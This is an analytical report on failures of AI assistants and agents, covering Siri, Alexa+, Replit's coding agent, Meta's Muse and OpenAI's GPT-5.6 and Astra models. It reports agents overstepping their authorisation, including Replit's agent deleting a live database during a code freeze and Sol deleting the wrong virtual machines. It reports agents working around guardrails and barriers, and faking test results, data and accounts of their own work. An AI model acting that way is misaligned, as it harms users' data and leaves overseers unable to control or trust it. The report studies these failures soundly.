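According to The Next Web, roughly 36 million devices are eligible for payments of $25 to $95 each. If every owner claimed, the $250 million fund would come to about $7 per device, a little over 1% of the $599 price of the iPhone 16e, the cheapest eligible model. The fund can pay $25 on at most 10 million devices (28% of the total) or $95 on about 2.6 million (7%), so payments in that range are possible only if most owners do not claim. The actual limits are lower because legal and administrative costs come out of the same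 fund.

*Apple Siri settlement* (Miller, 2026) reported in July that a judge had approved the deal. This must have been the preliminary approval that the agreement requires before buyers are notified. *iPhone owners included in Apple's $250 million settlement can begin filing claims* (Viviani, 2026) reported that claims had opened by September 21, and *Apple Intelligence Settlement* (Levine, 2026) gives December 21 as the deadline. Under the agreement's timetable, the final approval hearing would be in February 2027 at the earliest, unless the court chose another date. The Next Web reports that the settlement does not end all the litigation Apple faces over Siri.

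### Siri AI in use

Apple (2026) announced the rebuilt assistant on June 8, 2026 under the name Siri AI. Apple again promised personal context, actions across apps and answers about whatever is on the screen. The announcement included no success rates for any of these features. This time, however, developers could test the software the same day, and Apple promised ordinary users only a beta. Nine days later, *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims* (Jones, 2026) described repeating the demonstrations from Apple's presentation with questions about Jones's own data.

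Christoffel (2026) reported in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* that users received Siri AI with the iOS 27 update in mid-September 2026. Apple had allowed a year for its later features. Counting from June 2024, that year ended in June 2025, so the new Siri came about 15 months late.

Siri was often good at the personal requests that Apple had advertised. David Pogue, a technology writer, tried 125 requests. *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (Snell, 2026) describes surprising successes and a few failures, some because Siri could not connect to enough apps. It gives no success rate. Even a perfect score on 125 independent requests would leave an upper bound of about 2.4% on the failure rate, and one person's requests on one phone are not a random sample.

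Pogue also published a log of a day's use, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026). Siri gave a flight's departure time, found a hotel membership number and worked out from photos which barbecue restaurant Pogue had visited on an earlier trip. It also sent a photo to a family member when Pogue asked, a request that closely resembles the barbecue example from 2024.

Most of the requests in the log were to look something up, and the worst failure was a poor answer. When Pogue asked for the nearest food of any kind, Siri gave directions to a vending machine inside a locked government building, and Pogue walked there in the heat.

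Siri AI did not need the best available model to be useful. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, judged its models well behind those of the leading American labs, but thought its access to personal data and the phone's apps gave it an advantage that rivals could not match. Web browsing cut o3's errors, and access to the right information can similarly make up for a weaker model, at least when the task is to find something the user already has.

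#### Timers, lights and lists

Several users found that Siri had become worse at simple commands. In *Siri is broken*, davep (2026) reported mainly using an Apple Watch to set timers and reminders, which the old Siri did almost instantly. The new version took about 20 seconds at best and failed more often than not. In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) called the new Siri really capable but complained that it took several seconds to pause audio. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster podfeet (2026) said that Siri quickly found an email confirming an old donation but had become "hit or miss" at the requests podfeet made on long walks.

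The problems persisted in November. *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) collected complaints from Reddit that Siri failed to turn on lights or to recognise commands in certain accents. One user reported that Siri marked items off a shopping list as asked, but left some out when it read back what remained. It gave the same incomplete answer each time the user repeated the test, which illustrates that a system can be consistent and still be wrong. In most of the failed runs that Wan and colleagues examined, the agents also made the requested change correctly and then described the result wrongly.

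These reports can't establish how often Siri AI fails, because people post about an assistant when it annoys or delights them, and none of these writers ran the same commands many times on the old and new versions. But several independent users complained about slow or failed basic commands, including two who otherwise liked the product. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) likewise found Siri AI better than the old Siri but still plainly in a testing phase.

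Apple has limited the effect of these faults by making the new assistant optional. Stinson reports that users must switch it on in the settings and can return to the old version, now called Siri Classic. In November, Siri AI was still in beta, with no date for a full release.

### Alexa+

Amazon announced a language-model version of Alexa in September 2023, nine months before Apple's announcement. It demonstrated freer conversation and promised US customers an early preview, but did not release the new version widely in 2024.

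In January 2025 Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence, told the Financial Times that hallucinations had to be close to zero before release, and called them an unsolved problem across the industry. The following month the Washington Post, citing an unnamed employee, reported that Amazon had delayed the release until at least March 31 because the new Alexa was giving wrong answers to test questions.

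Amazon presented the product, now called Alexa+, on February 26, 2025. It would be free to Prime members and cost others $19.99 a month. Amazon said that Alexa+ could book restaurant tables, order a car and arrange an oven repair through the service marketplace Thumbtack without supervision. Users would have to trust the assistant a great deal to let it arrange a repair, since it has to choose a tradesperson, agree a time and give out their address.

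In March, a CNBC article quoted by the Wisconsin School of Business noted that Amazon had announced the upgraded Alexa but not yet released it, and that all consumer voice assistants had given incorrect answers and had trouble automating tasks. Amazon began early access at the end of that month, starting with owners of certain Echo Show smart displays. The Washington Post reported that some features shown in February, such as ordering takeaway through conversation, were not ready. Amazon widened access to about 100,000 users by May and a million by June.

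Reviewers found that Alexa+ could do new tasks but failed at some that the old Alexa had handled. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who tested Alexa+ in mid-2025, liked that it could book a restaurant table and set three kitchen timers from one sentence. But it did nothing when he asked it to cancel an alarm, which the old Alexa had done hundreds of times. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge wrote in December 2025 that since the upgrade, Alexa had failed to run a coffee-machine routine reliably and gave a different explanation almost every time.

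Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026, about ten months after early access began. Like Apple, it let users go back to the older assistant.

### Why a language model can be worse at a fixed command

The older assistants were well suited to setting timers. Software turned the user's speech into text. A classifier then matched the text to one of a fixed list of commands, such as "set a timer", and picked out the details the command needed, such as ten minutes. Ordinary program code carried out the command. Once the assistant had recognised the words, the same request produced the same result each time.

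This design can handle only the requests its developers foresaw. On his blog Pixel Envy, Nick Heer described the old Siri as a fairly standard command-and-control system whose limits users could discover only by trying requests that failed.

A language model generates text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from a range of likely continuations. To set a timer, it has to select the right tool and write a call to it in the exact format it accepts, with the correct values. It can choose the wrong tool, misname a lamp, or say it can't do something that it can. If the developer lets it choose among continuations at random, it may also respond differently to the same words on different days, much as Tuohy's coffee machine did.

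Responses are also slower, for related reasons. The model must do a lot of calculation before the assistant responds, and if the model is too big for the device, the device has to send the request to a server and wait for a reply. Davep's watch sometimes replied that the main device was not available, which suggests that a request the watch had once handled itself now depended on another device.

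The flexibility is still valuable. In a Techlicious comparison, the tester asked a beta of the new Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri named two, and when the tester asked it to turn those on as well, it did. A system that treats each command separately could not identify which alarms "those" were.

Suppose an old assistant recognises 70% of the ways people might phrase a command and carries out 99.9% of the commands it recognises. Its replacement carries out 97% of commands, however they are phrased. For a newcomer who speaks freely, the success rate rises from about 70% to 97%. A long-time user who gives ten commands a day, using phrases that worked on the old assistant, goes from one failure every 100 days to about one every three days. A test with varied phrasing would show a large improvement, even though the assistant had become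 less reliable for this user.

Developers can try to keep the strengths of both systems by sending simple commands to the old one and everything else to the model. But this requires a way to identify simple requests. "Set a timer for as long as it takes to boil an egg" begins like a fixed command but gives no duration for the old system to extract. Both systems also need access to what the user has just said, or the follow-up about the alarms fails. Apple's first design was a hybrid of this general kind. These difficulties may help explain why the company abandoned it, although Apple has not published a technical account.

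Wrong answers reportedly delayed Alexa+, and they were a good reason to wait, but correcting them would not necessarily have fixed the fault that kept Roose from canceling an alarm. To catch such faults, a developer would have to run the old assistant's most common commands many times on the new one and compare the two assistants' success rates and response times.

### The cost of the claim and the cost of the product

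| | Siri | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement | June 2024 | September 2023 |
| Quality given as the reason for delay | By Apple's head of software, and in leaked figures | By an unnamed employee |
| First release to customers | September 2026, as an optional beta | End of March 2025, in stages |
| Time from announcement to first release | 27 months | 18 months |

The delays protected users from the products' mistakes. If the early 2025 version of Siri had been released on the 36 million American phones in the settlement, each owner might have made one of the new requests a day. At a failure rate between a fifth and a third, Siri would then have failed 7 to 12 million times a day. Many of these failures would have been harmless refusals, but some would have been messages sent to the wrong person.

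The announcements affected customers long before that. Anyone who bought an iPhone 16 in September 2024 for the advertised new Siri had already paid, and then waited two years while Apple worked on its quality. Amazon's early claim probably cost its customers less, because the company had said in 2023 that the new Alexa would work on Echo speakers people already owned, so they had less reason to buy a new one.

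One reason to announce such a product early is that Siri can act inside another company's app only if that company adds support for it, which takes time. Federighi also told TechRadar that people had wanted a full picture of Apple's plans for AI. These are reasons to tell developers, and perhaps the public, what is coming, but not to advertise a phone already on sale on television with a feature that still failed too often to release. When Apple announced the new Siri in June 2026, it gave developers the software the same day, so people outside the company could check its claims three months before ordinary users got it.

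## Replit and Meta's Muse: failures after launch

Apple kept its unreliable version of Siri inside the company, so outsiders learned its failure rate only through a leak. Users themselves found the weaknesses of two other agents. One was the coding agent from Replit, whose website lets people build and run software, and the other was Muse, Meta's personal agent.

### A deleted database

In 2025 Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding". Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI system and accepting the code, often without reading it. Replit was therefore promising safety to people who were unlikely to notice a dangerous command. It made a narrower claim in its documentation, quoted by The Stack, that users could roll an app back to an earlier checkpoint and that this would also reverse any changes to the database.

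On July 12, 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, blogged about using Replit, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He spent nine days with the agent building an app for browsing a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

On July 18 Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the live production database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", under which the agent was to change nothing. SFist (2025) also quotes an instruction for the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces Lemkin's post, which also complained of the agent "constantly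 ignoring code freezes".

The agent also gave Lemkin false information. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists fabricated test results, fake data and a false claim that rollback was impossible. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs says the fake data consisted of about 4,000 invented user accounts. Lemkin seems to have believed the claim about rollback at first, although the documentation contradicted it. His data turned out to be recoverable.

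Several news reports called the fake data a cover-up. When Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error in judgment, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. This reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked why it did something will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that produced the earlier command. The record of commands is better evidence, but it shows only what the agent did.

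### Instructions and barriers

Two of the failures were in the model's behavior. It ignored an instruction and then misreported the facts. A third was in the product's design. Replit let the agent work on an unfinished app with full access to live data, so nothing prevented a bad command from changing the real records. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and Lemkin complained afterwards that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

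Data is permanently lost only if the agent issues a destructive command, the command reaches live data, and nobody can restore what it deleted. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent issues such a command in one session in 1,000 and that every such command reaches live data. A model ten times as reliable would still delete live data in one session in 10,000, while removing the agent's access to the live database would prevent all of these deletions without changing the model.

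The barrier is also far easier to verify than the model's reliability. An engineer can quickly check whether the agent's login opens the live database. The developer would need about 30,000 independent sessions without a deletion to show with 95% confidence that a model deletes data in fewer than one session in 10,000.

Confining an agent to a test database does not stop it from making false reports. It can still fill the database with invented people and falsely state that all the tests passed.

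### What Replit changed

Leo's Lightbulbs reports that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised, refunded Lemkin and conceded that the deletion "should never be possible". Within days, Masad announced several changes in a public post. Replit began rolling out the first of them that weekend, while the staging environment and planning mode were still in development.

| Change | Fault it addresses | Could Replit have made it before launch? |
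|---|---|---|
| Automatic separation of development and production databases | The agent could delete live data while building an app | Yes, by restricting access |
| A staging environment, where users can test an app before it goes live | Changes could reach live data untested | Yes |
| A planning mode, in which the agent can discuss the code but not edit it | Nothing enforced a freeze | Yes, by withholding the editing tools |
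| A requirement that the agent search Replit's documentation | The agent wrongly said that rollback was impossible | Yes, but it works only if the model uses what it finds |

The first three changes would have worked no matter how unreliable the model was. Software companies routinely kept test data and live data apart long before language models existed. Replit may have left this separation out so that beginners wouldn't have to understand why their app had two databases. But beginners were the users least likely to separate the data themselves.

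The fourth change, like giving o3 a web browser, lets the model look up a fact it does not know. It also bears on whether good answers must come before action. Separate databases would have prevented the deletion without improving the agent's answers. But once the data was gone, Lemkin needed to know whether the deletion could be undone, and the agent got it wrong. OpenAI has since tested its own models for this kind of data deletion.

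### What Meta claimed for Muse

Developers can test a coding agent on a copy of a database, but a personal agent has no equivalent, because its job is to send real emails and spend real money. Its developers have to rely on other safeguards, such as approval steps and limits on which data the agent can access.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, and did not call it a preview. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "doesn't just answer questions, it actually does the work" and that anyone can use without technical experience. The basic version was free, and heavier users could pay $20 or $100 a month.

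The announcement made four promises that later reports put in question:

- Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.
- Users choose which apps Muse connects to and exactly how much access it gets.
- Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that nobody else's agent can reach.
- A separate agent called the Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user when needed.

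All four can be tested, but the announcement contains no test results. In a longer post the same day, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta vice president Sheasha (2026) was more cautious, writing that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" but that Meta expected its safety systems to make them much rarer and less damaging. Meta's staff had used the agent since early 2026, and Sheasha admitted that letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". Meta had also staged attacks on Muse and paid outside researchers to find security flaws. On launch day it opened that programme to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000. These are good ways to find faults, but measuring a failure rate also requires counting the attempts that went well.

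Meta had published test results for Muse Spark, the model behind the agent. In its April report (2026), Meta judged the remaining catastrophic risks acceptable for release in Meta AI, its chatbot. Its July report (2026) covered version 1.1, including risks from chemical and biological weapons and from loss of control. Meta released version 1.3 six days before the agent, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Testing an earlier version for catastrophic risks provides little evidence about whether an agent connected to someone's phone will book a room without asking.

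An earlier Meta framework for agent security helps explain why the approval steps matter. Under the Agents Rule of Two, published in 2025, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating with the outside world. If an agent has all three, a hidden instruction in an email could make it send private data to an attacker. Muse needs all three to manage an inbox, so under Meta's rule its safety depends on supervision by the user or some other reliable check.

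### The state of Muse at launch

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had delayed a release of Muse in April to make the agent more secure. Shah said the extra work had allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar", but Meta did not publish a measure of that bar.

Reuters also saw internal posts from launch week, and its reporter Paul described the results as mixed. One employee found Muse so useful for arranging a honeymoon in Indonesia that it had become "the third participant". Another reported that the agent had worked around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos after a request to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, kept getting logged out, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

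A fourth employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without reporting them and sometimes switched the monitoring off for no apparent reason. Muse was unreliable at a basic task that ordinary software does well. The failure is easy to miss, because a user who hears nothing will assume that the tickets are not yet on sale. Meta's staff had therefore reported both security faults and basic unreliability before the company offered Muse to the public.

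Within three weeks, a user named Matt Robb complained publicly about Muse, which he had used to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Robb's screenshots show Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb had not realised that anyone was coming. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reports that Meta said it was investigating and that Muse usually asks for permission.

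It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on approval Robb had already given. "Sell this for me" is a vague authorisation. It might cover haggling, and a pickup requires an address, but many sellers would want to choose when to give a stranger theirs. If Muse had asked Robb before sharing the address, the answer would have made clear whether it had permission, whatever Robb had agreed to earlier.

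### Messages nobody had asked for

The most detailed evidence came on November 18. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) drew on more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour by Muse. Many came from a group where Meta employees report problems to the team that builds Muse. Some employees had received unsolicited career advice, or messages about childcare requests and product orders they never made.

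While chatting with one employee about the weather and tides for fishing, Muse said that the employee had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to somebody else. Another reported that Muse offered to message the seller of a coffee table in what was "not my conversation". *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a third said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If that account is right, the approval step failed on a purchase, as it had when OpenAI's Operator bought eggs.

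In early November a member of Meta's Superintelligence team explained the strange messages to colleagues. Meta had built in prompts that push Muse to engage users between sessions, and Muse appeared to be hallucinating in response. The made-up content tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Some users had received updates on Bitcoin balances.

If this explanation is correct, the product's design brought out a weakness in the model. Requiring a model to write an update when it has no news is much like giving it a test with no credit for "I don't know". Meta could reduce the problem without a better model by letting Muse stay silent and by blocking any message about a balance or order that does not match a record in the user's connected accounts.

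Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the balances or taken them from other users. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026), which summarizes the Reuters report, says the messages were confirmed as hallucinations, but the only named basis is Meta's own statement. Users can't trust what Muse tells them about their money if it invented the figures, but real figures from other users would mean that the separation between accounts had failed. Meta could check whether the two figures had appeared in any other user's data before the message was sent.

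### How Muse read Signal messages

In another complaint, which led to a test, an employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had default permission to read push notifications on Android phones.

Reuters tested whether Muse could do this, working with Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, which researches how AI affects society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three devices.

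| Device | Result | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse read the messages | Permission to read notifications |
| Apple laptop | Muse read the messages | Accessibility and screenshot tools |
| iPhone | The request failed | None |

Muse did not break Signal's encryption. Encryption protects a message as it travels between phones, but the recipient's phone must decrypt the message to show it. An agent that can read the screen or notifications can then read the text.

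The route also bypassed Meta's Connector tool, which lets users choose the apps that Muse can use. Muse could read a user's Signal messages even if the user had not connected Signal. This undercuts the promise that people choose exactly how much access Muse gets. More generally, blocking one route does little if the agent has permission to take another. The same request to Muse failed on the iPhone, which suggests that the device's restrictions mattered more than any judgment by the model about what the user wanted.

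Meta and its employee disagree about the Android permission. The company told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant, and that Android users must opt in to notification access. It added that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. Employees have different versions of Muse from the public, so the default that one of them found may not have applied to everyone. Or users may have agreed during setup without understanding that notifications include the text of private messages.

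### Meta's reply and the fixes

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Meta tests extensively and keeps updating its protections. Roberts added that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them. The reply did not cover every fault equally. Tests with Signal indicated that Muse's access to Signal messages was ongoing and could affect other people.

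Apple also changed its operating system in the week of the Reuters report, giving people more control over agents' use of data, after a columnist for Inc. Magazine accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on a Mac. Ma reports that Amazon does not let Muse shop on its site, and that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let agents act in customers' accounts. These barriers do not depend on Muse's reliability either, but they also stop it from doing work that customers want.

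Under Meta's terms of service, users are responsible for what the agent does. At launch, Meta also advertised purchase protections from the payment service Link, including free returns on eligible purchases. These protections can lower the cost of some mistakes, but they don't help a seller whose address has been given to a stranger.

### Failures without a count of uses

A well-documented incident shows that a failure can happen, and sometimes how. The Replit deletion showed both, because the company confirmed it and identified the missing barrier. Neither that case nor the posts about Muse can show how often these products fail, because calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times people used them.

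The failure rate depends on the missing number, which is how many tasks employees gave Muse. Suppose the posts describe 25 failures over the ten weeks between the launch of Muse and the Reuters report. That would be one failure in 560 tasks if 200 employees had each given Muse one task a day, but one in 140,000 if 5,000 employees had each given it ten a day. These usage figures are hypothetical, and Meta's real ones could lie outside this range.

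The number of failures is uncertain too. Employees don't report every failure, or notice every one, such as a ticket monitor that has silently stopped. If they reported only one failure in ten, both rates would be ten times as high. But employees may also try riskier requests than ordinary users do, and some have versions of Muse with functions the public lacks. For the same reasons, counting news stories is a bad way to compare products. A popular agent will produce more stories than an obscure one that fails far more often.

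The Signal finding depends less on a denominator, because testers could reproduce it by telling Muse to read the messages. The access comes from a permission, so it probably exists on any Android phone with the same version and settings, though the number of such phones is unknown. The employee had not told Muse to read the messages, and it is also unknown how often Muse does so without being asked.

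#### A rare fault among 10 million downloads

By mid-November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and Meta had disclosed that about a quarter of those who set up an account returned each day. If every download led to an account, Muse would have about 2.5 million daily users. The true number may differ because some people download the app but never set it up, and others use Muse through WhatsApp.

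If about 2.5 million people each gave Muse three tasks a day, and it made a serious error in one task in 100,000, it would make about 75 serious errors a day, or some 27,000 a year. This error rate is hypothetical, and nobody outside Meta knows the real one. Each person would have only about a 1% chance of suffering a serious error in a year. Most users could therefore truthfully call the agent dependable, even if dozens of others each day had an unwanted purchase or a stranger at the door.

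Testing before launch could easily miss a fault this rare. The smaller of the two hypothetical staff trials above, with 14,000 tasks, would have an 87% chance of containing no such error. A barrier that makes the worst outcomes impossible works whether or not a trial reveals the fault, which is a reason to build one before release even when a model has performed perfectly in testing.

After launch, the developer is best placed to report how often its agent fails. Meta promises each user a complete audit trail of Muse's actions. If it keeps comparable totals across accounts, it could support its description of the cases as isolated by publishing the number of purchases Muse has made and the share that went through without approval.

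## GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 Astra and dots: OpenAI's release decisions in 2026

OpenAI publishes some failure rates for its agents, unlike Meta, which launched Muse without publishing any. OpenAI already had test results when it made three release decisions between July and September 2026. It released GPT-5.6, a family of models that overstepped users' instructions more often than the previous version. It then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had a similar fault. A day after confirming the cancellation, it launched dots, which are agents that run continuously and use the older GPT-6 Astra.

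### Released with a known regression

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 in three sizes: Sol, the most capable, then Terra and Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the models went beyond the user's intent in coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to models being too eager to finish and assuming that an action is allowed unless it is clearly forbidden. It suspects the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings.

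In one example OpenAI gives from its own offices, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later reported that some work on machine 6 may have been lost. The mistake resembles a guess on a factual test, because Sol filled in missing information when it could have asked for it.

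OpenAI tests for this kind of damage by planting a user's changes and data among the files of a coding task. The avoidance score is the share of runs in which the planted material survives. A model could get a perfect avoidance score by doing nothing, so OpenAI also measures the share of runs in which the material survives and the model completes the task correctly. Sol scored 0.83 on avoidance, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5, and both scored 0.44 on the combined measure.

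OpenAI called Sol's avoidance score "slightly below" its predecessor's and noted that the combined scores matched. If both scores cover the same runs, subtracting one from the other gives a less reassuring result.

| Outcome of the run | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task correct, user's data intact | 44% | 44% | 37% | 32% |
| Task not correct, user's data intact | 44% | 39% | 44% | 41% |
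| User's data overwritten | 12% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

Sol completed no more tasks safely than GPT-5.5 did, but about five more runs in every hundred ended in a destructive failure instead of a harmless one. The combined score doesn't show this because it counts an unfinished task and a ruined file as the same result. OpenAI did not report the number of runs. Distinguishing a gap of this size from chance at the usual 95% level would take roughly 380 runs per model.

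OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful with existing data. For GPT-5.6, it dropped those instructions and instead trained the models to avoid overwriting data, so that they could work more independently. Training should protect customers whose prompts omit the warning. But correcting a trained habit requires more training, which takes longer than the few minutes needed to rewrite a prompt. If OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 with its cautious prompt, both the model and the instructions differed in the comparison, so nobody can tell which change lowered the score.

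OpenAI kept its rules on asking for confirmation in the prompt, partly so that it could revise them quickly. In tests of computer use, Sol asked before 98% of financial transactions, down from 100% for GPT-5.5. ChatGPT agent had also asked before every financial transaction in OpenAI's 2025 tests. Sol asked before 99% of high-stakes messages, up from 98% for GPT-5.5, but its score on a general measure was one point lower, at 93%. The drop on financial transactions may matter to users who rely on being asked, because GPT-5.5 had no recorded failures in these tests and Sol failed to ask before one transaction in 50.

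OpenAI knew of these results when it released the models, and it advised users to supervise coding agents, particularly in long sessions. Supervision does not always prevent damage. For example, Sol stopped when the user whose virtual machines it was clearing objected, but it had already removed the files.

### Forecasting faults from past conversations

OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation to try to estimate how often a fault will occur in ordinary use, which invented test tasks can't show. OpenAI takes real conversations with GPT-5.5, removes the final reply from each and has the new model write another. An automatic grader then labels faults in the new replies. OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 through the same process and compares the two simulated rates, because any distortion in the method should affect both models similarly.

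OpenAI measures the distortion by comparing the simulated GPT-5.5 with the real one. The median error was a factor of 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, such as misrepresenting finished work, and 1.2 for replies that break OpenAI's content rules. If the true rate of a fault were 30 in 100,000 replies, a 1.5-fold error would produce a forecast of 20 or 45.

OpenAI forecast that Sol in ChatGPT would give about 30% fewer replies that misrepresented what the model had done and 10% fewer that concealed its uncertainty. It used a lenient statistical test that would flag about one category in ten even if nothing had changed, so a single small improvement could be due to chance.

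Coding agents are harder to replay because their commands change files. OpenAI uses another AI model to simulate the output each command would have produced. To test the simulation, OpenAI showed a grader pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The grader picked the simulated session 42% of the time. A perfect simulation would have been picked 50% of the time.

OpenAI ran this simulation on its employees' coding work and sorted the faults by severity. The third level covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking. Only behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan ranks higher, and OpenAI found none from Sol. Sol took third-level actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' actual use showed an increase of similar size, which is some evidence that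 the simulation works.

The simulation replaces only the last turn of a recorded session, so it can't reveal problems that a new model would gradually create for itself over many hours. OpenAI also could not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release, because it had since changed the method too much for a fair comparison.

GPT-5.6 also shows that a model's answers can improve while its actions get worse. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI expected its chat replies to be more honest about finished work. But the same model overstepped more often as a coding agent. A company that used factual accuracy to decide when its agent was ready would have missed this regression.

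### GPT-6 Astra and a score of zero

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages from September 3, starting with businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In the launch post, OpenAI told users they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

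OpenAI supported this claim with more evidence than Meta or Replit gave for theirs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The company designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but left a safe way to finish each one. It ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, a written instruction on when the agent should stop and ask.

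| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adding the written policy, which is a few paragraphs long, cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, roughly as much as switching to Astra without the policy. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks. Even with the policy, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in about one case in 23, although ordinary errands should contain fewer traps.

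Deployment simulation gives a better idea of how the models behave in normal work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. Its grader flagged 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's as third-level faults or worse. The difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the grader were right and the work resembled OpenAI's, a programmer who gave an agent 20 such tasks a day would meet a serious overstep about every 37 working days with Sol and every 80 with Astra.

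Some of Astra's remaining faults would matter more in an unsupervised agent. One user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing software checks and merge the fixes under certain conditions. Astra scheduled the helper, gave it every available permission over the user's chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. The user had not asked for these extra permissions.

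In the launch post, OpenAI also reported how often its models went beyond their intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Another result in the same card shows why the warning was needed. OpenAI put the models in simulated office jobs where they ran into a barrier, such as a refusal of access, and recorded whether they looked for a way around it. Sol did in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI's other safeguards would probably have stopped many of the attempts. Still, both tests concern respect for limits, and Astra's failure rate was 0% in one and 19% in the other, so a customer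 who knew only the 0% figure would badly misjudge how the model responds to barriers.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

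Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than the previous version at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting its work to users (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which also draws on the Journal's report, adds that the model carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It also sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done.

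These two faults make each other worse. If an agent oversteps in one task in 1,000 and fails to report one in ten of those oversteps, the user has an unnoticed problem once in 10,000 tasks. If both rates double, unnoticed problems become four times as common. Users can usually correct an overstep that the agent reports, and an agent that describes its work badly but stays within its instructions does limited damage.

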